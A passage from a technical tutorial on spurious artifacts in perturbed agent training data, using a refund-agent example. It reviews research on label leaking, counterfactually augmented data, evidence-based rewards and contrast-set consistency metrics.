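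Collecting more data from the same source won't remove an artifact. Gardner and colleagues model biased collection as a process that discards some examples. In the shop, the developers might ask a language model to throw out intact records that look broken. If it discards a fraction $r$ of the intact records containing "N/A" and keeps all the perturbed ones, the perturbed share becomes

$$\hat p \approx \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

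With $r = 0.46$, the share is about 0.65 regardless of how many records the developers collect. A larger dataset only makes the skew easier to detect and to learn. The signature here comes from the quality filter, so inspecting the generator would not reveal it.

The statistic depends on what Gardner and colleagues call the competency assumption. In a competency problem, no single feature carries information about the label; only combinations do. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but someone who understands English knows it can also appear in a scathing one. Under this assumption, every significant correlation between a word and a label is an artifact.

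Agents' tasks often violate the assumption. For example, a "service unavailable" error would have a very high $z$ in any sensible training set, even though it is evidence rather than a signature. The statistic can therefore only identify possible signatures, and developers still have to check whether each one changes which action is right.

### Why some edits remove artifacts

Gardner and colleagues also used the statistic to test whether small edits by people remove artifacts. They compared original and edited texts from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, and IMDb, a dataset of favourable and unfavourable film reviews. In BoolQ, many words in the original questions correlated with "yes", but almost none correlated significantly after editing. In IMDb, the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

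They explain the difference by how often an edit changed the label. Every edit did in IMDb, while the median rate across words in BoolQ was 43%. Suppose 65% of the reviews containing a particular word are favourable, and the edits leave that word in place. If every edit reverses the label, the share falls to 35% in the edited reviews, so the word is just as informative as before. If half of the edits reverse the label, the share becomes $0.5 \times 65\% + 0.5 \times 35\% = 50\%$, and the word no longer helps a model predict the label. Their proof assumes that edits affect each word independently, which real edits don't, so they offer the result only as a guideline. They suggest changing the label in about half of the edits and monitoring the statistic.

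The shop's generator broke this guideline because every edit changed the correct action from "pay" to "hold back". Only edited records end in "null", so adding more intact originals would not help. "Null" would appear equally often with both actions if half of the edited records were sham perturbations, which would still end in "null" but keep a valid return field and the label "pay". Here they would be used for training. Counterfactually augmented data, which pair each example with a minimally edited version that has a different label, can carry the same risk, since anything the edit adds may predict the new label.

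### When the generator knows the answer

The SNLI workers had the label before they wrote the sentence, and so did the program behind FN+. A generator that has the label can encode it in the output, even if the generator is a single formula. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found such a leak while training an image classifier to withstand deliberately misleading changes to pixels (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). Their procedure had four steps.

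1. For an image $X$ with true label $y_{\text{true}}$, the generator computed the gradient of the classifier's loss $J$. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would make the correct label less likely.
2. It shifted every pixel by a small fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction: $X^{\text{adv}} = X + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{\text{true}})\big)$.
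3. Kurakin and colleagues trained the classifier on batches that were half clean and half perturbed.
4. They tested it on new images, both clean and perturbed by the same formula.

These perturbations cut accuracy from 76.8% to around 40% in a classifier trained only on clean images. After training that included perturbed images, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on perturbed ones, depending on $\epsilon$. The perturbations were designed to cause errors but had made the correct label easier to identify, which Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The pattern of brighter and darker pixels depended on the true label, and the one-step formula was regular enough for the classifier to learn to infer the label from the pattern.

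They then replaced the formula with one that ignored the true label and shifted each image towards the class the classifier considered least likely. The perturbations therefore no longer contained any information about the correct label that the classifier couldn't work out from the image. Trained and tested with this version, the classifier scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0 to 73.4% on perturbed ones, so the perturbations made the task harder again, as intended. The leak also vanished when the generator used the true label but took many small steps, presumably because the resulting perturbations were more varied.

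Someone has to know which field justifies a refund to generate perturbed data for agents, but developers can still separate the edit from the label. The generator could delete a randomly chosen field from each record, and a separate program could then check whether the record still supports a refund. Deletions would then appear both in records where a refund is correct and in records where it isn't. The drawback is that most random deletions would remove irrelevant fields, such as the customer's middle name, so developers would need many more records to get enough cases where the return field is missing.

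Label leaking also suggests a warning sign after training, which is that the agent chooses correctly more often on perturbed inputs than on clean ones. An agent that holds back too readily would show the same pattern, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a leak.

### What the checks can't settle

A baseline that fails doesn't prove the data are clean. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Together the two words identified the label, but neither did alone. Any baseline given only one sentence therefore learned nothing from the code, although a model given both could score perfectly without understanding either.

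Real data contain weaker versions of this pattern. On ordinary SNLI, Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which usually looks irrelevant to a person, raised the score to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the cases the first model had missed. In the shop, the generator might save each damaged record a few seconds after the customer's message arrives, whereas real records are hours or days old. The difference between the two timestamps would then identify every damaged record, even though neither timestamp is suspicious by itself. Baselines should therefore include comparisons between fields as well as single fields.

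A successful baseline also doesn't prove that a model trained on the full input relies on the giveaway. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected examples that simple models had solved using giveaways. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old answer. RoBERTa, trained on all of SNLI, including its giveaways, gave the new answer in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The paper's title therefore overstates the result a little, but the model clearly used the premise most of the time.

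ALFAgent's data had the opposite effect. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on those runs, and both found the faulty step almost every time. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after that step, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, far more than that of models without the fine-tuning. A giveaway that predicts almost every label, like this one and the shop's "null", is probably more dangerous than one that predicts two-thirds of them.

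If developers find a leak, deleting the examples that the baseline solved can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it becomes a clue to those labels. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the check after each round of deletion and comparing the result with random deletion of the same number of examples. On VSI-Bench, a model scored 12.4 points higher with the images than without them. Using hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions widened that gap to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. For perturbed agent data, repairing the generator and running it again is usually better than deleting examples, because it preserves the difficult cases and takes little more than computing time.

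### Where signatures hide in agent data

Generators often use fixed settings for good practical reasons, but each setting can give away the perturbation if the output is used for training. The generator in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) always alters the first tool call of a run and shifts any date it changes by 180 days. The one in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) delays messages between agents by about 15 seconds and adds a special argument only to the calls it forces an agent to repeat. Both studies use these settings to test agents or monitoring tools, where the settings do no harm. Developers who train on similar data could first remove the decisive evidence from all records, then work through the following list.

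| Where to look | Possible signature in the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Damaged records end in "null" or repeat a phrase from the generator's prompt | Compute $z$ for every token and short phrase |
| Size and structure | Damaged records have fewer blank lines or a different field order | Train a classifier on counts and field order |
| Formatting | The generator writes dates or capitals differently from the database | Compare spelling, spacing and date formats |
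| Altered values | Every false return date is exactly 180 days off | Plot the differences between original and altered values |
| Position | The generator always damages the first record the agent opens | Score rules that use only the step number |
| Timing | Damaged records arrive late or have very recent timestamps | Compare delays and the gaps between timestamps |
| Metadata | Damaged records have a special order number, file name or status code | Train a classifier on metadata alone |
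| Later steps | The agent's reasoning or the customer's replies stop after the damage | Compare the steps before and after each perturbation |
| Setting | Certain customers or products appear only in damaged records | Predict each label from the customer or product alone |
| Filtering | A quality check discards intact records that contain "N/A" | Compute $z$ before and after the filter |

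## What training on paired edits does and does not teach

Developers can also try to cancel giveaways without finding them. They train the agent on each record together with a twin, a copy edited just enough to make the opposite action right. In the shop, one copy of an order has its return field and is labeled "pay", while the other lacks the field and is labeled "hold back". The customer's name, the product and the price are identical in both, so they occur equally often with each action and can't help the agent choose. The same is true of any other mark that was in the record before the edit, even one nobody has noticed.

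Training on paired edits doesn't stop an agent from learning to spot marks that the edit adds, such as the "null". It also has problems when the edits leave no such marks, and researchers disagree about how much it helps.

### What the edits cancel

Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in 2020. They asked crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that each gave the opposite verdict, changing only what the reversal required. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect on a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word. Trained only on the original reviews, the classifier had "horror" among its most negative words and "romance" among its most positive, although both words name genres, not opinions. The workers left "horror" in place, so each horror review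 appeared in the data once as favourable and once as unfavourable. A classifier trained on both versions gave such words little weight.

The benefit depends on keeping the original reviews in the training data. Gardner and colleagues found that the edited reviews alone have about as many artifacts as the originals. These artifacts point in the opposite direction, so the two sets of artifacts cancel out when the reviews are combined.

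Kaushik and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 1,700 reviews and their 1,700 revisions, and separately on 3,400 ordinary reviews. They tested the classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Those trained on the paired data were more accurate in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 percentage points. The largest gain was for BERT, an early pretrained language model, whose accuracy on tweets rose from 72.6% to 82.8%.

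The benefit of training on paired edits depends on how the edits are made. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews when trained with human revisions, compared with 80.0% when trained on ordinary data. With edits from four programs that reversed the sentiment automatically, it scored between 61.8% and 78.4%. Those programs date from 2017 to 2020, and current language models edit much better, but a poor generator can clearly make training with paired edits worse than training without them.

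Kaushik and colleagues explain the benefit with a model that predicts $y$ from two numbers. The first, $x_1$, causes $y$. The second, $x_2$, doesn't, but it correlates with $x_1$ because both depend on a hidden third factor. If the model sees $x_1$ exactly, linear regression gives $x_2$ no weight. Now suppose it sees $x_1$ with a random error of variance $v$. If every other variance and coefficient is 1, their formulas reduce to

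$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2v}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{v}{3+2v}.$$

The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 without error, 0.6 and 0.2 at $v=1$, and approach 0 and 0.5 as the error grows. A cause that is hard to measure therefore loses weight to an easily measured cue. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect understanding of text acts like this error. Editing $x_1$ while leaving $x_2$ unchanged breaks the link between $x_2$ and $y$, so $x_2$ gets no weight however poorly the model measures $x_1$.

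In the shop, the missing field corresponds to $x_1$ and "null" to $x_2$. The generator changes both together, which preserves the link between them.

To test the explanation, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones, either in the passages that the workers had edited or everywhere else. If the edited passages contain the causes, noise there should lower accuracy on unfamiliar text more than noise elsewhere. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when every word in one of the two parts was replaced.

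| Classifier | Noise in edited passages: IMDb | Noise in edited passages: Yelp | Noise elsewhere: IMDb | Noise elsewhere: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | about −11 | −28.7 | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The results mostly fit. Noise outside the edited passages slightly improved the performance of the support vector machine, a simple classifier, on Yelp. It didn't help BERT, but it did less than half as much damage as noise inside those passages. When Kaushik and colleagues used a model's attention or gradients to pick the important passages, the pattern disappeared, so the human editors had found something that these automatic methods missed.

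This test couldn't rule out that problem in the shop's data, though, because the missing field and the "null" are both part of the edit, and adding noise there would destroy both.

### Comparing twins with ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, repeated the comparison for natural language inference. Their paired set combined 1,700 SNLI examples with edited versions of them, for a total of 8,300. They trained RoBERTa on this set, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone, and tested each model on MultiNLI. Training on the paired set gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

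The more varied wording in the ordinary set may explain this. The paired set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals. A twin repeats most of its original, so a model learns less about language from it than from a new example.

On one test, the model trained on pairs did worse than both the model trained on ordinary data and the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but introduces "not", a word associated with contradiction in SNLI. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an association already present in the originals.

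Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying people for edits, since an edit takes a person about as long as a new example. That argument doesn't apply to the shop, where a program can produce a twin for almost nothing. The shop is choosing between its records alone and its records plus twins, and Huang and colleagues did find a gain from adding edits in that comparison. The harm on negation is a more relevant warning for the shop, because it shows that adding twins can strengthen a shortcut.

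Dataset size and model strength may partly explain the disagreement with Kaushik and colleagues. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that paired SNLI data helped on MultiNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better. BERT scored 60.2% when trained on the full paired set and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, while the stronger RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. RoBERTa could presumably already learn from ordinary examples what the edits would have taught it. Today's agents run on far stronger models, so paired edits may add little to their general accuracy. Developers would then use them mainly to teach a specific distinction, such as when to withhold a refund.

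### When the edits cover only some of the reasons

A good decision often depends on several pieces of evidence, but a generator may change only one. Joshi and He use a linear model to show why changing only one can backfire. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Two features, $r_1$ and $r_2$, are real reasons for the label, and a third, $s$, is spurious. Each feature equals $y$ times a strength ($\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ or $\mu_s$) plus random noise with variance 1.

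1. In the original data, all three features go with the label, so a model fitted to these data uses all three, including $s$.
2. An editor reverses the label by moving $r_1$ to the other side and leaves $r_2$ and $s$ alone.
3. In the edited copy, $r_1$ agrees with the new label, while $r_2$ and $s$ still match the old one.
4. Across both copies, the average of $y\,r_2$ is $\tfrac12(\mu_2-\mu_2)=0$, and the average of $y\,s$ is zero for the same reason.
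5. A linear model fitted to both copies therefore gives $r_2$ and $s$ no weight. It has stopped using the spurious feature but has also lost a real reason.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the real signal is in $r_1$. Suppose $\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2=1$ and $\mu_s^2=1$, and write $m=\mu_1^2$. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared distance from an ideal model that uses both reasons and ignores $s$, on test data where $s$ is unrelated to the label. Training without edits gives an error of $\tfrac16$. Training with the incomplete edits gives

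$$\tfrac12-\frac{m}{1+m},$$

which is below $\tfrac16$ only if $m>\tfrac12$. In this model, editing a reason that carries less than half of the signal is worse than not editing at all. Joshi and He's own threshold is higher, at about 0.767, because their proof leaves out the correlation between $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the test data. Both features follow the label, so they correlate with each other, and including that term gives the expression above. Their qualitative conclusion doesn't change.

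The shop may withhold a refund because the item hasn't come back, the return belongs to another order, or the refund is going to a stranger's bank account. If the generator only deletes return fields, the account holder's name matches the customer's in both copies of every pair, so the agent can't learn to check the name from the paired data.

Joshi and He looked for the same effect in real edits. They sorted the SNLI edits into six types, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, and tested it on all six. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edits, and the baseline used 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

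| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on word swaps raised accuracy only on word swaps and lowered it on every other type of edit. Training on phrase swaps generalised better, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the others. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 5 points, and the negation test had only 80 examples.

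The damage isn't inevitable. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Joshi and He put 683 examples from word-swap pairs into a training set of 9,427, and accuracy rose on all five edit types tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. They repeated the SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edits. Training with insertions left accuracy on negation unchanged at 77.3%, but the gains on the type of edit used in training shrank to between about 1 and 4 points.

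Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit in the SNLI set while keeping it at 1,400 examples. For the refund agent, it therefore seems better to mix a few examples of each of many kinds of broken evidence into a large set of ordinary records than to use thousands of records with the return field deleted.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

Paired training can turn editors' habits into new cues. Joshi and He examined SNLI hypotheses that contain "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was already the most common label for them in the original data, and adding the edited examples increased its share, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence. They then tested models on sentences that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. On such sentences from MultiNLI, the model trained on pairs scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for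 the model trained on ordinary data. On the test that adds "and false is not true", the scores were 49.6% and 57.5%, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found. The shop's "null" is the same kind of habit, except that it is completely consistent.

An obvious response is to add counterexamples in which only the real reason or only the cue is present. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tracked what a small network learns as the number of counterexamples grows. They used the number sequences that Lovering and colleagues later adopted, in which the cue is the presence of the number 2 and the real reason is a pattern such as a repeated number. The cue and the reason appeared together in half of the 200,000 original sequences and were both absent from the other half. They then added between 10 and 100,000 counterexamples of each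 kind. In the shop, the two kinds would be records that lack the return field but have no "null", and records that end in "null" but have a valid return field.

When Jha and colleagues added sequences with the reason but without the cue, accuracy on such sequences rose from the start. But accuracy on sequences with neither stayed flat or fell until they had added about 2,000 examples, or 1% of the data. They think the network was still relying on the cue, but was switching its answer from "no" to "yes" when the cue was absent. A refund agent that made this change would begin to hold back on records without "null", including good ones. A test on damaged records alone would show only the improvement. With more of these sequences, accuracy rose in all four combinations of reason and cue, which no rule based on the cue alone could achieve.

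Adding sequences with the cue but without the reason had a different result. For the two patterns that were hardest to detect, the network reached perfect accuracy on three of the four combinations but never became reliable when the reason appeared without the cue. The hypothetical agent C behaves the same way, holding back only if the return field is missing and the record also ends in "null".

This qualifies the earlier suggestion to make half of the edited training records sham perturbations. Doing so would stop "null" from predicting caution by itself, but the rules "missing field" and "missing field plus null" would still fit every training record equally well. The shop also needs training records that lack the field and don't end in "null". Jha and colleagues found that when sequences with the reason alone were almost absent, adding other counterexamples didn't improve accuracy on those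 sequences, however many were added. When sequences with the reason alone made up about 1% of the data, adding the other counterexamples sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a third cue, such as particular pairs of adjacent numbers, which didn't help in the test because the test used different numbers.

The network in these experiments had about 13 million parameters and no pretraining, and each task had one reason and one cue. A large language model may need far fewer counterexamples, especially if it already detects missing fields easily. But the experiments give developers a reason to test all four combinations after each change to the training data, because improving performance on one can worsen performance on another.

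### Pairs and sequences with unchanged answers

Later methods also train on changes that should leave the model's response the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. Its method, Crome, uses another language model to rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

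The rewriting could leave traces, just as the shop's generator does. Crome therefore takes two answers, including pairs it has just created, and puts them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the correct label is a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest at $\Delta=0$. A reward model that simply preferred the wording of one version would give it a higher score under the unrelated question too, and the loss would penalise that.

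The control was a version of Crome without these neutral pairs, and every version with them did better. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8% with Crome, 82.5% with RRM (an earlier augmentation method) and 81.2% with ordinary training. Crome also did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 ways of altering the text without changing its meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. With a Qwen model, however, it scored 3.1 points below RRM on the hard chat questions.

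With Crome's ties, a reward model could still learn to use the wording only when an answer fits the question, because it would score unrelated answers equally. Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that keep the original question, in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. This version did best on the tests with altered text, although such rewrites are rarely exact. In the shop, the equivalent is a refund request with a valid return field and a "null" at the end, labelled "pay".

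*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) combines edits that should change whether the model answers with edits that shouldn't. Its method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, builds four contexts for each question. The first has no useful evidence, the second has part of the evidence needed, the third has just enough, and the fourth adds redundant or harmless text. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the last two.

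For context $i$, let $s_i$ be the log-probability of starting the correct answer minus the log-probability of abstaining. Counting the contexts from zero, the central term of the loss is

$$\max(0,\; s_1+k)+\max(0,\; k-s_2).$$

One loss term reaches zero only if the model prefers abstaining by a margin $k$ when it has partial evidence and prefers answering by the same margin when it has enough. Another term penalises a drop in the score when the extra text is added.

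Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B in four ways on 2,400 questions drawn from the same set of contexts. Results are in percent. The last column comes from separate questions whose contexts don't support an answer.

| Training | Abstains with too little evidence | Answers with just enough | First answers at the right point | Unsupported answers on separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.4 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 9.5 |
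| Same four contexts, with a rejection token | 92.5 | 93.0 | 78.1 | 10.1 |
| Refusal learned question by question | 90.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 16.3 |
| Sufficient contexts only | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 77.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the last column comes from including insufficient contexts in training. The special loss adds only 0.6 points over the rejection-token method, which could be chance because there was a single training run. The full method is also less robust to redundant text. Its preference for answering remained after the text was added in 71.9% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the rejection-token method.

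If contexts with enough evidence are usually longer, a model could lower the loss by abstaining on short contexts instead of checking for evidence. It could also score well on the first three measures, and perhaps on the fourth, since the separate questions come from the same benchmarks. Adding redundant text wouldn't expose this rule because it makes a sufficient context even longer. A better control would replace the missing fact with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

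### Rewards based on hidden evidence

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward an agent directly for being influenced by what it reads. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching. Such an agent may decide on an answer from memory and search only to confirm it, and a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage that. Their method, CIPO, takes the step $a$ that the agent wrote after a search and computes its probability twice. The second time, it blocks the model's attention to the retrieved passages $E$ while leaving everything else in place. The reward is

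$$\frac1n\Big[\log\pi(a\mid h,E)-\log\pi(a\mid h,\text{blocked }E)\Big],$$

where $h$ is the history before the passages and $n$ is the number of tokens in the step. It is positive if the passages made the step more likely.

Used alone, the evidence reward encourages the agent to respond to evidence whether or not it is relevant, as the ablation for Qwen2.5-7B shows. With only a reward for correct answers, the agent used supporting evidence in 21.9% of cases and irrelevant evidence in 11.3%. With only the evidence reward, these figures rose to 48.5% and 28.9%. Adding the answer reward to the evidence reward taught the agent which evidence to use, raising its use of supporting evidence to 60.7% and reducing its use of irrelevant evidence to 9.1%. The average answer score was 0.504 with both rewards, compared with 0.372 with the answer reward alone and 0.430 with the evidence reward alone.

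The answer reward can do this only if relying on the wrong thing leads to wrong answers, and in the shop's training data it doesn't. An agent that reads only the "null" chooses correctly every time. The "null" also makes its next step more likely, so the agent earns both rewards. Guo and colleagues used ordinary search results, where no generator had marked the passages that called for a different answer.

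*CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward than CIPO to train agents that answer questions about a three-dimensional scene after calling a tool to look at it. After supervised training, one agent paid little attention to the tool's output. Among 71 of its counting errors where the true number wasn't zero, it answered "zero" nearly half the time, and hiding the output made little difference. CARE-3D rewards a tool call by how much its output raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a fixed placeholder. Misleading evidence therefore lowers the reward, whereas CIPO can still reward it because CIPO scores whatever the agent did next.

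How the evidence is hidden matters a lot. The table compares a Qwen3-VL-4B agent's scores on two benchmarks. All four versions also made the agent try tools it rarely chose.

| Evidence reward | MSQA | Beacon3D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| Compared with a fixed placeholder | 65.7 | 64.5 |
| Compared with random tokens | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| Compared with another tool's output | 21.2 | 14.5 |

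The placeholder helped by one or two points, while the other comparisons did worse than having no evidence reward. Another tool's output may often support the correct answer too, and then the difference no longer measures the value of the evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the placeholder is also unnatural and could distort the scores. But the agent can't learn to use it as a cue, because it appears only when the reward is computed, not in the attempts the agent learns from.

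They also edited the tool's output directly. After edits that changed the correct answer, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4% for the supervised agent but only from 56.8% to 55.9% for CARE-3D. Irrelevant edits had almost no effect on either agent. Checking both kinds of edit comes much closer to testing whether an agent uses the evidence than measuring overall accuracy does. However, the comparison doesn't include an agent trained by reinforcement learning without the evidence reward, so the improvement may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

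Even CARE-3D's reward could not distinguish the shop's agents A and B. Agent A follows the return field and agent B follows the "null", but both pay on 95% of intact records and withhold payment on 95% of damaged ones. Suppose each withholds payment half the time when a placeholder replaces the whole record. Both agents then get a reward of $\ln(0.95/0.5)=0.64$ on intact and damaged records alike, because the placeholder hides both the evidence and the signature.

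Hiding only the return field would distinguish agent A from agent B. When the record is intact, the right action is to pay. With the field hidden and no "null" present, agent A's probability of paying drops from 0.95 to 0.10, while agent B's drops only to 0.90. The reward is $\ln(0.95/0.10)=2.25$ for agent A and $\ln(0.95/0.90)=0.05$ for agent B. This assumes that a hidden field affects the agent the same way as a missing one, which developers would have to check. They must also know exactly which part of the observation is decisive. In the shop, they know this because the generator deletes that field, but in a long research or coding task the decisive evidence may be spread over many files and messages.

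## Paired tasks that differ only in the evidence

Evaluators can also test a trained agent by changing only the decisive evidence. They give the agent two otherwise identical versions of a task and check that it pays in one and withholds payment in the other.

### Contrast sets

Language researchers worked out how to write such tests before agents existed in their present form. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) addresses gaps in ordinary test data. For example, SNLI's test set has almost no entailed hypotheses containing the giveaway word "sleeping", so it won't show whether a model relies on that word. Nobody can write enough examples to fill every such gap, so Gardner and colleagues write slightly different versions of individual test examples instead.

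Let $x$ be a test input and $d$ a measure of distance between inputs. A contrast set $C(x)$ is a sample of inputs $x'$ with $d(x,x')<\epsilon$, usually ones whose right answer $y'$ differs from the answer for $x$. A model with predictions $\hat y$ is consistent on the set if

$$\hat y(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x',y')\in C(x).$$

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right. The published scores count the original example as part of the set. No formula captures which sentences are close in the relevant way, so experts judge closeness instead of computing the distance $d$.

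The experts were mostly the people who had built the datasets. They listed the abilities they wanted a dataset to test, picked examples from its test set, and made small edits aimed at each ability. In a dataset about the order of events, changing "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reversed the order. In a dataset of sentences about pairs of photos, they changed "two" dogs to "three" in a sentence, or replaced one of the photos. Small edits leave the original's artifacts in place, so a model that relies on those artifacts will repeat its old answer. The experts made their edits without looking at any model's output, because doing so would have biased the tests towards that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

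The scores of strong models of the time fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table gives the scores for five of the datasets, in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
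| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples weren't much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals. The consistency scores aren't comparable between rows, though, because a larger set gives a model more chances to fail. An NLVR2 set has two edits on average, and an IMDb set has one.

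The last row shows a weakness that paired tasks can reveal but an ordinary test misses. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the final phrase describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it describes the spaghetti. The program tested on this choice scores 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure, but its consistency on the pairs was 17.3%. Since the choice has two sensible options, this means the program almost always gave the same answer in both versions.

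If a model fails a contrast set, its rule is wrong somewhere near the original example. Gardner and colleagues stress that a model can also pass with a wrong rule, because the experts who write the set cannot cover every nearby case.

### Reading consistency against accuracy

A more accurate model will complete more sets by luck alone. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore compare a model with an imaginary one that gives equally many correct answers but scatters them at random. With $n$ pairs and $a$ correct answers out of $2n$, the probability of exactly $c$ complete pairs is

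$$P(c\mid a)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the complete pairs, the second counts the ways to choose which of the other pairs have one correct answer, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which answer is correct in each of those. Relative consistency is the probability that the random model completes $c$ pairs or fewer.

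Suppose the shop tests an agent on five pairs of records and it chooses correctly on seven of the ten. It must have completed either two or three pairs. The seven correct answers can be placed in 120 ways, of which 80 give two complete pairs and 40 give three. Two complete pairs is therefore the most likely result for an agent with this accuracy, even though two out of five looks poor.

With many pairs, the random model's consistency is close to the square of its accuracy, so a model with lower consistency than another can have higher relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović imagine two models tested on 100 pairs. The first has an accuracy of 65% and a consistency of 45%, and the second has 75% and 55%. The second is better on both measures and is the one to deploy. But random placement would give consistencies of about 42% and 56%, so the first model completes more pairs than expected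 from its accuracy and the second slightly fewer. Their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%.

Johnson and Marasović also rescored some of the contrast-set results. The spaghetti program had an average accuracy of 55.3% and a consistency of 17.3%. Placing its correct answers at random would give a consistency of about 31%, so it is far below chance and its relative consistency is near zero. A model that answered questions about cause and effect had almost the same consistency, 17.6%, but its average accuracy was only 40.1%, for which random placement would give about 16%. It is therefore slightly above chance, with a relative consistency of 97.8%.

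That shortfall is what to look for in an agent. If the two versions call for opposite actions and the agent does the same thing in both, it is right exactly once per pair. An agent that always pays therefore has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero, whereas one that tosses a coin has the same accuracy but a consistency of 25%. A high relative consistency is harder to interpret because the calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult. Both versions of an easy task tend to be easy, which raises consistency whether or not the model is especially sensitive to the edit.

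### Pairs for agents

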